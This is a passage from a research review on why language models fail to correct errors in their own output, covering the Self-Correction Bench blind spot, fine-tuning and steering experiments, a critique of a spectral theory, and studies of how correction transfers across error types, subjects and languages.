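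### Correction words in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data. Ordinary fine-tuning data consist mostly of polished answers, so they contain many examples of replying to people but very few of a reply correcting itself partway through. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several datasets. In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median example had none of these words, and the 95th percentile was one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, both of which contain the output of reasoning models. These counts exaggerate the difference in corrections, because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers and "However" often has nothing to do with an error.

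A fine-tuning experiment tests the explanation more directly. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts.

| Dataset | Model's turn, before | Model's turn, after | User's message, before | User's message, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 0.829 | 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 0.971 | 0.347 |
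| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% | 0.889 | 0.212 |

The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the training examples came from outside mathematics, because Tsui set a length limit that excluded most of the mathematical ones. The model therefore learned to reconsider its text mostly in other subjects and then did so in mathematics. This is good evidence that the habit of reconsidering can transfer, but weaker evidence about the skill of repairing errors, since the model could already solve many of these problems when the error was in the user's message.

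The change in the blind spot is partly an artefact of measuring it as a ratio. On SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, the model became less accurate when the error was in the user's message, which shrinks the blind spot even if self-correction doesn't improve. If that accuracy had stayed at 65.2% on GSM8K-SC, the blind spot after training would have been 0.443 instead of 0.347. On PRM800K-SC, accuracy with the error in the user's message rose, so the model may have become better at those problems. The strongest evidence of better self-correction is the 34-point rise in accuracy on GSM8K-SC when the error was in the model's own turn, which better problem-solving can't easily explain.

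Tsui also ran a control to test whether the correction passages caused the improvement, and concludes that they account for a large share of it. But the solutions left in the control data still ruled out wrong multiple-choice options, which is much like trying an answer and correcting it, so the control can't fully isolate the effect of the correction passages. The experiment also covers only one 8-billion-parameter model. Every text in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that learned to doubt everything it wrote would score well.

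The result doesn't conflict with Wu and colleagues' failure to teach correction with injected errors (see "Training on artificial errors"). Wu's group trained on artificial errors and tested on natural ones. Tsui did nearly the reverse, training on reasoning models' own traces and testing mostly on errors that GPT-4.1 had planted.

Training on far more traces also reduced the blind spot, but not evenly. DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning traces, and their average blind spot was 84.1% smaller than that of the corresponding ordinary models. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 0.49 on the trivial questions in SCLI5, compared with 0.088 after Tsui's short fine-tuning.

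A model that has learned to correct errors in one format may not correct them in another. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a "thinking" phase, depending on how the chat template sets up their turn. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of errors in its own turn when thinking and only 4.5% when not, even though its parameters were identical in both modes.

### The role direction and the word "Wait"

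To see how the model represents the difference between the two turns, Tsui recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each error. Averaging the difference between the two conditions gives a direction in activation space:

d = mean over errors of (h_internal − h_external).

Here h_internal is the activation when the error is in the model's turn, and h_external is the activation when it is in the user's message. From the middle layers onward, directions calculated separately from each dataset were more similar than expected by chance. Tsui then multiplied the GSM8K-SC direction by a chosen strength and subtracted it at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own turn. If the direction matters for correction, this should make the model treat its own error more like a user's.

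The table shows the results at strength 3. As a control, Tsui used a random direction of the same size.

| Model and dataset | Error in model's turn | With the role direction | With a random direction | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SCLI5 | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
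| Qwen2.5-7B, SCLI5 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K-SC | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM800K-SC | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

The role direction did significantly better than the random one in every case except SCLI5 with Qwen2.5. It therefore has a causal effect that transfers between datasets, but at this strength it closes only 15–18% of Qwen2.5's gap on the two mathematical sets. A strength of 5 raised Qwen2.5 to 60.8% on GSM8K-SC but lowered Llama to 27.3% on SCLI5. At that strength, Llama also sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting itself, as if the earlier text had been a user's message. This is consistent with the direction encoding position in the conversation as well as, or instead of, who made the error.

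Adding "Wait" works much better and takes no training. It reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" helped less, with accuracies of about 60% on GSM8K-SC, compared with 79.6% for "Wait". Tsui chose "Wait" because several reasoning models often start with it after an error. QwQ-32B did so in 72.5% of cases on GSM8K-SC.

The word "Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism from the role direction. Tsui found that it shifted the activations along that direction only as much as a steering strength of 0.09 would in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen2.5. Perhaps models learn in pretraining that a reconsideration tends to follow such words.

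"Wait" may also help for a more mundane reason. It prevents the model from ending its turn and hints that something is wrong, which is always true in this benchmark. Comparing it with a neutral word would show how much of the gain comes from making the model continue. In ordinary use, adding "Wait" to every answer could also make the model change some right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that a user's message starting with "Wait" generally did no better than the same message without it. The user's message already gave the model a reason to reply, which may be what "Wait" supplies in the model's own turn.

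### What happens with the model's own errors

In the tests described so far, somebody else put the errors into the model's "own" turn. Tsui also tested errors that the models had made themselves, taken from two existing collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2. By definition, the model had left these errors uncorrected, so its accuracy in its own turn was zero and the blind-spot formula would be uninformative. Tsui instead presented each error to the same model in a user's message and counted how often it then reached the right answer.

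It did so for only 4.3–10.8% of them. The range covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and both mathematical and factual errors. For two of the models, the table compares this rate with the rate for the benchmark's errors, always with the error in the user's message.

| Model | Errors planted by GPT-4.1 (GSM8K-SC) | Errors by another language model (PRM800K-SC) | Its own errors (ProcessBench) |
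|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 57.6% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 18.1% | 9.9% |

The problems also get harder from left to right, which explains some of the fall. But when Tsui left out ProcessBench's two sources of olympiad-level problems, the figures in the last column rose only to 12.5% and 12.4%.

Much of the rest probably comes from which problems contain the errors, and this may also explain the gap that Wu and colleagues found. GPT-4.1 can plant errors in solutions to problems that the model can easily solve, while the model's own errors occur only on problems it got wrong. Suppose that a model solves 90 of 100 problems and can solve those 90 again when it replies to a flawed solution. On the other 10, a new reply succeeds one time in ten. If someone plants an error in all 100 solutions, the model corrects 91 of them, but it corrects only one of its own 10 errors. Its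 knowledge and its tendency to use that knowledge are the same in both cases, so the test with planted errors greatly overstates how many of its own errors it can correct.

This limits what developers can gain by activating a dormant ability. In the example, a method that made the model treat its own text exactly like a user's would raise its accuracy from 90% to 91%, and only if it changed no right answers to wrong ones. Injected errors can show that a model fails to use knowledge it has, as Tsui intended, but not how many of the model's actual errors this failure causes. Tsui says the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail in use. The abstract of an earlier version of *Self-Correction Bench* gives the 64.5% and 89.3% but no result for models' own errors, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily misread those figures.

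Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. This is reasonable, since a model may have relevant knowledge that it doesn't use in a single reply. But the range could overestimate the effect of changing the role, because some of the successes may be lucky second attempts that would have happened without showing the model its error. Asking each model the original question again, with some randomness in its output, would help to estimate how many successes were due to luck.

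Planted errors could understate the problem, because a model may judge them less leniently than its own errors. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested 10 frontier models as judges and found that they were most lenient towards actions they had just generated, and much less lenient, if at all, towards actions by other models or people. However, this bias concerns ratings, and a stricter rating doesn't give a model the knowledge it needs to repair an error.

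### Reasoning models that continue from unhelpful thoughts

Reasoning models do much better on Self-Correction Bench, where their blind spots are small and sometimes negative. But a small blind spot only means that a model corrects errors in its own text about as often as errors shown by someone else. On PRM800K-SC, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces has a blind spot of 0.005, yet it fails about half the time in both conditions, with accuracies of 49.1% and 48.9%.

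In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful text at the beginning of a model's thinking and let the model continue. They compared the model's accuracy with and without the inserted text on the same problems. The main tests used DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on science, mathematics and programming problems.

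Yang and colleagues used four kinds of thought. Uninformative thoughts were filler. Irrelevant thoughts were about a different question, and misdirecting thoughts were about a slightly altered version of the right one. Incorrect thoughts addressed the right question but reached a wrong answer; these came from a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers also cut some of the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to 10% of their length.

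When asked directly, most of the models could tell that the first three kinds were unhelpful, and larger models were better at it. But all the models were much less accurate at judging incorrect thoughts than at solving the same problems from scratch. The instruction for each kind of thought named the defect to look for, such as solving a different question, which makes the task easier than noticing the defect unprompted.

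Recovery was much worse. Every kind of inserted thought lowered accuracy, in the most extreme case by 92% of its original value. The largest losses came from irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. Irrelevant thoughts are the most telling case, because large models recognised them almost perfectly when asked but still continued from them.

Larger models weren't better at recovering from irrelevant thoughts. With the 10% versions, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern. According to Yang and colleagues, larger models are more likely to continue in line with the text they are given.

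In 28 of 30 examined failures after short irrelevant thoughts, the 70-billion-parameter model continued with the irrelevant question. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but it only checked steps within its current line of reasoning, not whether it was answering the right question. In 16 of 30 successes, a similar pause led it back to the original question. The failures therefore came from checking the wrong thing, not from a lack of correction words, which these models write in abundance.

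This may be why a cue helped less here than in Tsui's tests. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Even after the larger gains, the models were at most about half as accurate as they were without an inserted thought. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

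One plausible explanation is the correction distribution. The R1-Distill models learned from the traces of another reasoning model, and those traces would rarely have begun by solving a question nobody had asked. The models therefore probably saw many examples of rechecking a calculation and few of abandoning the whole question. Yang and colleagues didn't examine the training data for this. Their test, like Self-Correction Bench, is also limited because the models didn't start down these paths themselves. "Training and testing self-correction for unfamiliar errors" covers related experiments that place wrong answers in earlier turns of the conversation.

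### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They describe the model's internal state at token t as a vector hₜ and assume that each state is the previous one plus an update:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ measures how a small change in one state affects the next. Multiplying these matrices over all T tokens gives F, which measures how an early disturbance affects the final state. The spectral radius ρ(F) is the largest absolute value among F's eigenvalues. If ρ(F) is below 1, applying F repeatedly shrinks every disturbance toward zero. If it is above 1, at least one kind of disturbance keeps growing. Petrova and Vejsiu also assume that the matrices Jₜ are bounded and that the leading eigenvalue isn't repeated.

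The paper's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ(F) ≥ 1. The idea is that an error in the model's own text disturbs its later states so much that the wrong continuation seems at least as likely as the right one. An error from outside supposedly doesn't have this effect because it enters as fixed text.

The argument fails at this last step. In Self-Correction Bench, the error in the model's turn is also fixed text, and the model processes it with the same parameters as a user's message. F doesn't depend on whose turn the error is in, so it can't explain why the turn matters. The proof also assumes without justification that a growing disturbance is harder to detect, when it could just as well be easier. The first assumption doesn't describe a standard transformer, where the "previous state plus an update" structure links successive layers at one token, not successive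 tokens.

A second theorem concerns correction words. It gives each word a sensitivity κ between 0 and 1, which measures how much the word changes the model's state, and claims that the word triggers correction if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

In their proof, Petrova and Vejsiu derive the opposite inequality, that κ must be smaller than this threshold to keep the spectral radius below 1, and then reverse it without a valid reason. The threshold is also zero or negative whenever ρ ≥ 1, the range in which their theory predicts a blind spot. For the Llama model in their tests, with ρ = 1.31, it is −0.13, so every word should work. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ ≥ 1, and they check it against "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where their main theorem implies no blind spot to remove.

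The experiments don't establish that the theory is right. Of the four language models tested, the two with a spectral radius above 1 had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and the two below 1 had blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But the two above 1 are ordinary fine-tuned models and the two below 1 are reasoning models, so the difference in training, rather than the spectral radius, could explain the results. Petrova and Vejsiu class both reasoning models as products of RL, although one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, learned by imitating another model's traces.

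They also report that predictions matched measured blind spots to within 3.2%. But the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size, and the 3.2% comes from a straight line fitted to the measurements. Their main results give an uncorrected blind spot of 64.5% for the four models, but the models' individual figures average about 36%. The 64.5% figure is identical to Tsui's average for 14 mostly different models. Until someone reproduces the measurements and repairs the proofs, there is no good reason to prefer the theory to the simpler explanation from training data.

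## Transfer to new error types, subjects and languages

A model that learned to fix dropped carries in arithmetic solutions written in English may later have to fix a misread question, a faulty program or a solution written in Korean. The tests that best control which errors a model has seen use older, smaller systems trained to correct text written by people. Because these systems never had to correct their own output, the tests are only indirect evidence about self-correction.

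### Unseen patterns in grammar correction

In *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, Mita and Yanaka (2021) trained grammar correctors and tested them on error patterns from the training data and on new ones. They define an error pattern as a wrong word paired with its replacement, such as "run" for "runs". The familiar patterns appeared in new contexts, and the new patterns were of the same error type, such as "smile" for "smiles".

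The study used a model without pretraining because the researchers couldn't have known which patterns a pretrained model had already been trained on. One dataset came from a small artificial grammar with 15 words for each part of speech, which kept the vocabulary familiar. The other came from about 2 million sentence pairs based on language learners' writing.

The table gives F₀.₅ scores, which combine precision P (the share of the model's edits that are right) with recall R (the share of errors it corrects) and give precision more weight:

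F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

| Error type | Artificial sentences, seen patterns | Artificial sentences, new patterns | Learners' sentences, seen patterns | Learners' sentences, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 99.6 | 46.1 | 87.8 | 6.3 |
| Verb form | 99.2 | 56.9 | 86.4 | 6.3 |
| Word order | 99.1 | 84.0 | 74.9 | 9.3 |
| Word formation ("quick" for "quickly") | 98.4 | 29.4 | 87.8 | 3.8 |
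| Noun number | 97.5 | 65.6 | 83.8 | 12.5 |

On the artificial sentences, Mita and Yanaka also checked whether the model had made any edit, right or wrong, where the error was. By this measure it detected all five types of error in new patterns, but it often put in the wrong word. Word order held up best, probably because the model can fix it by moving words already in the sentence. Every sentence the model was given contained an error, so we can't tell how often it would have changed a correct one.

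The sharp drop in scores on learners' sentences is harder to interpret. The new patterns in these sentences are those that occurred only once in the whole collection, so they probably include rarer words and odder mistakes than the seen patterns. Many of the sentences also contain other errors. The score for noun number was 12.5 in sentences with several errors and 24.2 in sentences with no other error, but even 24.2 is far below the score for seen patterns.

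For "smile" and "smiles", the score on artificial sentences rose from 44.2 with no example of the pattern to 48.1 with one and 58.8 with two. Mita and Yanaka therefore recommend including one or two patterns for every word. That is practical for a known vocabulary, but nobody can list in advance every way a long argument might go wrong.

The word "smiles" appears many times in a modern language model's pretraining data, so the model would have much less trouble with this particular correction. But the gap between finding an error and correcting it may carry over to language models. The grammar correctors could find errors that they couldn't correct, as we would expect if finding errors depends on general cues and correcting them depends on specific knowledge.

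### Artificial bugs and real ones

Bug detectors have the opposite weakness. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studies simple bugs such as variable misuse, where a program uses one variable in place of another. Real examples are scarce, so developers usually train detectors on bugs made by a script that swaps a variable at random in a correct program.

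He and colleagues fine-tuned CuBERT, a model pretrained on source code, in this way. It was nearly perfect on test programs with the same kind of artificial bug. When they replaced those bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they also added a lot of correct code, to resemble a real repository, precision dropped to 3%.

The 3% precision mostly reflects how rare bugs are. In the main experiments, a detector trained only on artificial bugs was tested on 336 functions with a real variable misuse and 61,539 correct ones. It flagged about 35% of the faulty functions and about 5% of the correct ones, the latter figure calculated from its precision. With equal numbers of each, nearly nine in ten of its warnings would have been right. The fall in recall is therefore a better measure of how badly recognition transferred. The imbalance still matters for self-correction,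 because most steps in a competent model's reasoning are right, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

He and colleagues then added a second training phase on a small number of bugs among many correct functions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for the 336 variable misuses.

| Training | Found | Also located | Also repaired | False alarms |
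|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial bugs only | 119 | 85 | 73 | about 3,350 |
| Artificial bugs, then artificial bugs among many correct functions | 21 | 19 | 18 | 38 |
| Artificial bugs, then real bugs among many correct functions | 46 | 44 | 40 | 25 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the bugs in the second phase were real. Using real bugs more than doubled the number found and reduced false alarms. For another type of bug, wrong operators, the number found rose from 29 to 216 out of 491.

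The second phase used only 626 real variable misuses, but it depended on the first phase of training on artificial bugs. A detector trained on the real data alone flagged nothing, and when another was trained on a single mixture of real and artificial bugs, fewer than 6% of its warnings were correct. Training on artificial errors first can therefore help, even when they're a poor substitute for real ones.

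Once the detector found a bug, it usually chose the right repair (73 times out of 85 in the first row). It only had to pick from the other variables available at that point in the program, whereas the grammar corrector had to produce the right form of a word. The number of possible repairs therefore partly determines whether recognition or replacement fails first after a shift.

Training on real errors isn't always better than training on artificial ones. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), models fine-tuned on real bugs did worse on artificial test bugs than models fine-tuned on artificial bugs. The real and artificial bugs differed in kind but also came from different projects, so either difference could explain the result. Still, the result fits the view that models do better when the training errors closely match the test errors.

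### Whole types of error

Neither experiment held out a whole type of error. Mita and Yanaka changed the words within a type, and He and colleagues changed where the bugs came from. A stricter test would be to train a model to correct only calculation errors, for example, and then measure how well it corrects misreadings of the question in problems of the same subject and difficulty.

Studies that do this for correction are hard to find. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) comes close in its design. It divides the errors that chatbots make in conversation into known and unknown types. The system must assign the chatbot's last message to a known type or recognise that it belongs to a new one, and must write a definition for any new type. It doesn't have to repair the error. The small classifier that located mistakes in tasks it hadn't trained on (see "Recognising an error and repairing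 it") didn't repair them either.

### From mathematics to other subjects

There is more research on transfer to new subjects. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution. They first fine-tuned each model on a few thousand traces from MATH. Each trace contained up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a check that rejected it, and then a correct solution and a check that accepted it. The model itself generated the wrong solutions, and the researchers masked them during training so that it would not learn to reproduce them. Harder problems got longer traces.

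Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems, also in mathematics. In the version that did best on average, the model received a reward of 1 if its last solution was right and −1 otherwise. They then tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on four other kinds of task: logic (FOLIO), predicting what code does (CRUXEval), general questions that take several steps (StrategyQA), and the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro.

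| Model | Logic | Code | General questions | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training | 37.9 | 40.8 | 61.1 | 46.0 |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 58.1 | 48.0 | 88.7 | 49.8 |
| After fine-tuning and RL | 61.6 | 50.9 | 90.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 61.6 | 28.0 | 81.2 | 44.7 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 56.7 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 53.7 |

Accuracy rose on all four, and Ma and colleagues conclude that checking and correcting are general skills that carry over from mathematics. The last two rows, which show other models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, give reason to doubt this. The Instruct version didn't have this training, yet it scored exactly as well as the S2R model on logic and achieved two-thirds of its gain on general questions. The Instruct version did much worse on code, but Eurus was within a point of the S2R model on code and ahead of it on science.

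Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, before any RL. On logic, fine-tuning accounts for 20.2 of the 23.7 points. This is also odd because Ma and colleagues rely on RL to make correction effective, citing Kumar and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning usually fails to do so. A simpler reading is that the starting model, which had no instruction tuning, learned from the traces how to work through a problem and state an answer.

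### What would show that correction transferred

Accuracy on a new subject can't show whether self-correction transfers, because a model can also improve by getting more answers right the first time. In this invented example, two kinds of training raise accuracy by the same amount.

| Out of 100 problems in a new subject | Before training | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first attempt | 50 | 60 | 50 |
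| Wrong turned right | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Right turned wrong | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Right in the end | 50 | 60 | 60 |

Only model B learned to correct itself. It repairs 24% of its wrong answers, while model A repairs 5%, slightly less than the 6% before training.

To test whether correction transfers to a new subject, researchers would have to record a model's first and last answers on that subject, before and after training, and compare how often it fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones. They would also need a control model trained on the same problems without the corrections. Because training changes which problems a model gets wrong, it would help to also have every model correct the same set of wrong solutions. This second test can't replace the first, because models fix errors in others' solutions more easily than in their own.

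S2R would make it easy to measure how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones, because each solution and each check is a separate step in the output. Ma and colleagues calculated these rates for mathematics, where RL increased the first and reduced the second. But their comparison across subjects gives only accuracy and some examples of corrections. It shows that the models became more accurate outside mathematics and can correct themselves there, but not that they do so more often than before.

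*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) measures recovery more directly, by inserting errors into models' reasoning and checking whether they still reach the right answer. Recovery was similar on GSM8K, its variant GSM-Symbolic, and MATH-500. The paper concludes that the ability is general rather than specific to a dataset, but all three datasets cover only mathematics and the errors are artificial. It tests existing models, so it doesn't compare a model before and after training in one subject.

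Two experiments from earlier sections come closer to testing transfer. Kumar and colleagues trained on MBPP, then counted the programs that self-correction repaired and broke on HumanEval. Tsui measured recovery from planted errors in mathematics after fine-tuning on mostly non-mathematical traces. Both found an improvement, though the first tested only short Python programs and the second didn't use the model's own errors.

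### Better accuracy with less correction

The problem with accuracy is clearer in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), which trains models in two stages. The first stage, an existing method called Step-DPO, teaches a model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. The second stage starts from a solution that already contains a wrong step. It teaches the model to prefer flagging and fixing that step over carrying on from it. The loss for each example is

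L = −log σ(β · log[πθ(c | h) / πref(c | h)] − β · log[πθ(w | h) / πref(w | h)]).

Here h is the problem and the solution so far, including the wrong step. c is a remark that the step is wrong, followed by a correct version, and w is the next step that would follow if the error went unnoticed. πθ is the model in training, and πref is a frozen reference model. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as c becomes more probable relative to w. The full method is SFS-DPO, and a variant, SFS-DPO-R, adds an explanation of each error written by GPT-4o.

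All the training data came from GSM8K and MATH. The unfamiliar tests were 385 problems from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam and 272 university-level problems in science and mathematics. The table gives the change in accuracy averaged over seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from their individual scores.

| Training | Entrance exam | University problems |
|---|---|---|
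| Step-DPO only | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| SFS-DPO | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| SFS-DPO-R | +4.0 | +4.2 |

Step-DPO doesn't train models to correct errors, yet it accounts for about three-quarters of SFS-DPO's gain on the entrance exam. Step-DPO alone achieved 9.6 points of the largest improvement, which was 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The correction stage added more on the university problems, an average of 2.5 points, or about seven problems out of 272. The paper doesn't report significance tests for either set. The correction stage also gave the models more practice at producing correct steps, which could have raised accuracy without any transfer of self-correction.

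A separate comparison, on GSM8K and MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, looks at correction itself. LEMMA is another method that trains models on corrected errors.

| Method | Error recall | Self-correction rate | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFS-DPO-R | 35.9% | 23.9% | 87.1% | 51.7% |
| SFS-DPO | 33.2% | 28.8% | 86.7% | 51.0% |
| S2R | 54.6% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 48.7% |
| LEMMA | 49.9% | 45.3% | 83.3% | 48.5% |

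The most accurate models flagged about a third of their wrong steps, compared with half for the other models. A more accurate model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, but a lead of two or three points in accuracy seems too small to explain this gap. The paper argues that its models correct more selectively, while the others correct out of habit. That may be true of unnecessary corrections, but it doesn't explain the lower error recall, which counts only steps that really are wrong.

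The self-correction rate is ambiguous. The paper defines it as the share of self-corrected solutions that turn out right, but later discusses it as how often the model corrects itself. Under the stated definition, the new method's corrections led to right answers much less often than its rivals' did, whereas under the later usage, the new method only corrected itself less often.

The lead in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Ma and colleagues reported 55.0% on MATH-500 and 87.3% on GSM8K for the same Llama model after full S2R training with RL, compared with 48.7% and 84.4% in this table. The two papers used different samples of MATH, but the untrained model scored lower in theirs (48.0% versus 50.4%), so their sample wasn't obviously easier. The newer paper describes its rivals as supervised baselines, and its figures for S2R are close to those Ma and colleagues reported before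 RL.

Nobody measured error recall or the self-correction rate on the entrance exam or the university problems, so the results on these unfamiliar problems show only that accuracy transferred. Self-correction may not have transferred, because the results on familiar problems show that one model can be more accurate than another while catching fewer of its own errors.

### From English to Korean

Changing only the language is a more controlled test than changing the subject, because the problem and its solution stay the same. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* tested how well models revised students' wrong solutions to mathematics problems, in English and in Korean translation. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 67.8% of cases in English and 34.7% in Korean, and Qwen2.5-7B in 73.4% and 39.3%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a smaller gap, scoring 82.4%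 in English and 68.6% in Korean. Giving the instruction in English while leaving the problem in Korean improved all three models' scores by only about 6 or 7 points.

The researchers then looked for neurons that matter for processing Korean by switching off individual neurons and recording how much each layer's output changed. Disabling 100 of these neurons in Llama's early layers cut its success rate at correcting errors in Korean from 34.7% to 8.8%, while disabling random neurons made almost no difference. The researchers think the early layers convert Korean into a representation close to English, which the model then reasons in.

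To strengthen this conversion, they trained only 100 of the early neurons, on up to 1,000 traces that start in English, then mix the two languages, and end in Korean. The table compares the effect on solving problems with the effect on correcting the students' solutions.

| Model and language | GSM8K | MATH | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean, before | 57.5 | 31.2 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean, after | 74.9 | 47.3 | 43.2 |
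| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 79.5 | 48.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean, before | 66.4 | 50.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean, after | 79.7 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 81.4 | 68.9 | 73.4 |

On MATH, both models ended up almost as accurate in Korean as in English, but their ability to correct errors stayed 18 to 25 points lower in Korean. This is direct evidence that accuracy can transfer to a new language much more fully than correction does, so MATH scores alone can't show whether the language problem is solved.

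RL in Korean gave very different results depending on whether this tuning came first. For each dataset, the table shows how many of 100 earlier wrong solutions the trained models identified as wrong and corrected.

| Model | GSM8K, RL alone | GSM8K, tuning then RL | MATH, RL alone | MATH, tuning then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
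| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

The study concludes that RL needs a model that can already reason in the language. But the tuning data consisted of self-correction traces, so the models may also have benefited from practice at correcting. Tuning on ordinary Korean solutions would have helped separate the two explanations. Practice alone probably isn't enough, because other ways of training on the same traces led to less correction after RL, particularly on MATH. The researchers suggest that the traces, which came from problems about as hard as GSM8K, didn't prepare the models for harder ones.

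The researchers explain Qwen3's 4% on GSM8K by saying that the model can solve most of these problems without revising anything. The measure is therefore limited, because a model that ignores the wrong solution and solves the problem afresh may count as failing to correct itself, even when its answer is right.

### Where thinking models recover

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compares thinking models, also called reasoning models, with instruct models, which developers tune to follow instructions without reasoning at length first. The study covered 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also accept images. GPT-4o judged each response for behaviours such as self-correction and for seven kinds of failure, such as invalid inferences. Among responses with at least one failure, the recovery rate is the share that still reach the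 right answer.

| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (puzzles with images) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered more than twice as often as instruct models did on the first three benchmarks, but less than half as often on LogiQA2. The instruct models were also more accurate overall on LogiQA2, at 58.4% compared with 54.1%. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute this to the instruct models taking shortcuts more often (34.2% of responses, compared with 20.3%), which tended to work because quickly recognising the form of an argument helps on this task.

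That explanation also shows why recovery isn't the same as correction. Skipping a necessary step counts as a failure, so a right answer reached by a shortcut counts as a recovery even though the model repaired nothing. Another of the seven failures is the lucky guess, defined as a right answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess also counts as a recovery. The judge was also given the correct answer, which may have influenced what it labeled a failure.

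Some better evidence suggests that correction itself helped. Thinking models corrected themselves in about 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for the others. Among responses with a failure, those that included a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those that didn't. To rule out differences between problems, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH questions eight times. On the same question, responses with a self-correction were right 27 points more often in the thinking version and 8 points more often in the instruct version. These are still correlations, and they don't show how well correction carries over to LogiQA2 or any other subject, because the comparison didn't control what the models had trained on.

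### The shifts side by side

The table sets each result beside the quantity that the researchers measured.

| Study | Shift | Result | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and Yanaka | New word pairs within a known type of grammatical error | Scores 15–69 points lower on artificial sentences and 66–84 lower on learners' | Correction of other people's sentences, with detection measured separately on artificial ones |
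| He and colleagues | Artificial bugs to real ones | Recall down by 56% | Detection of bugs in other people's programs |
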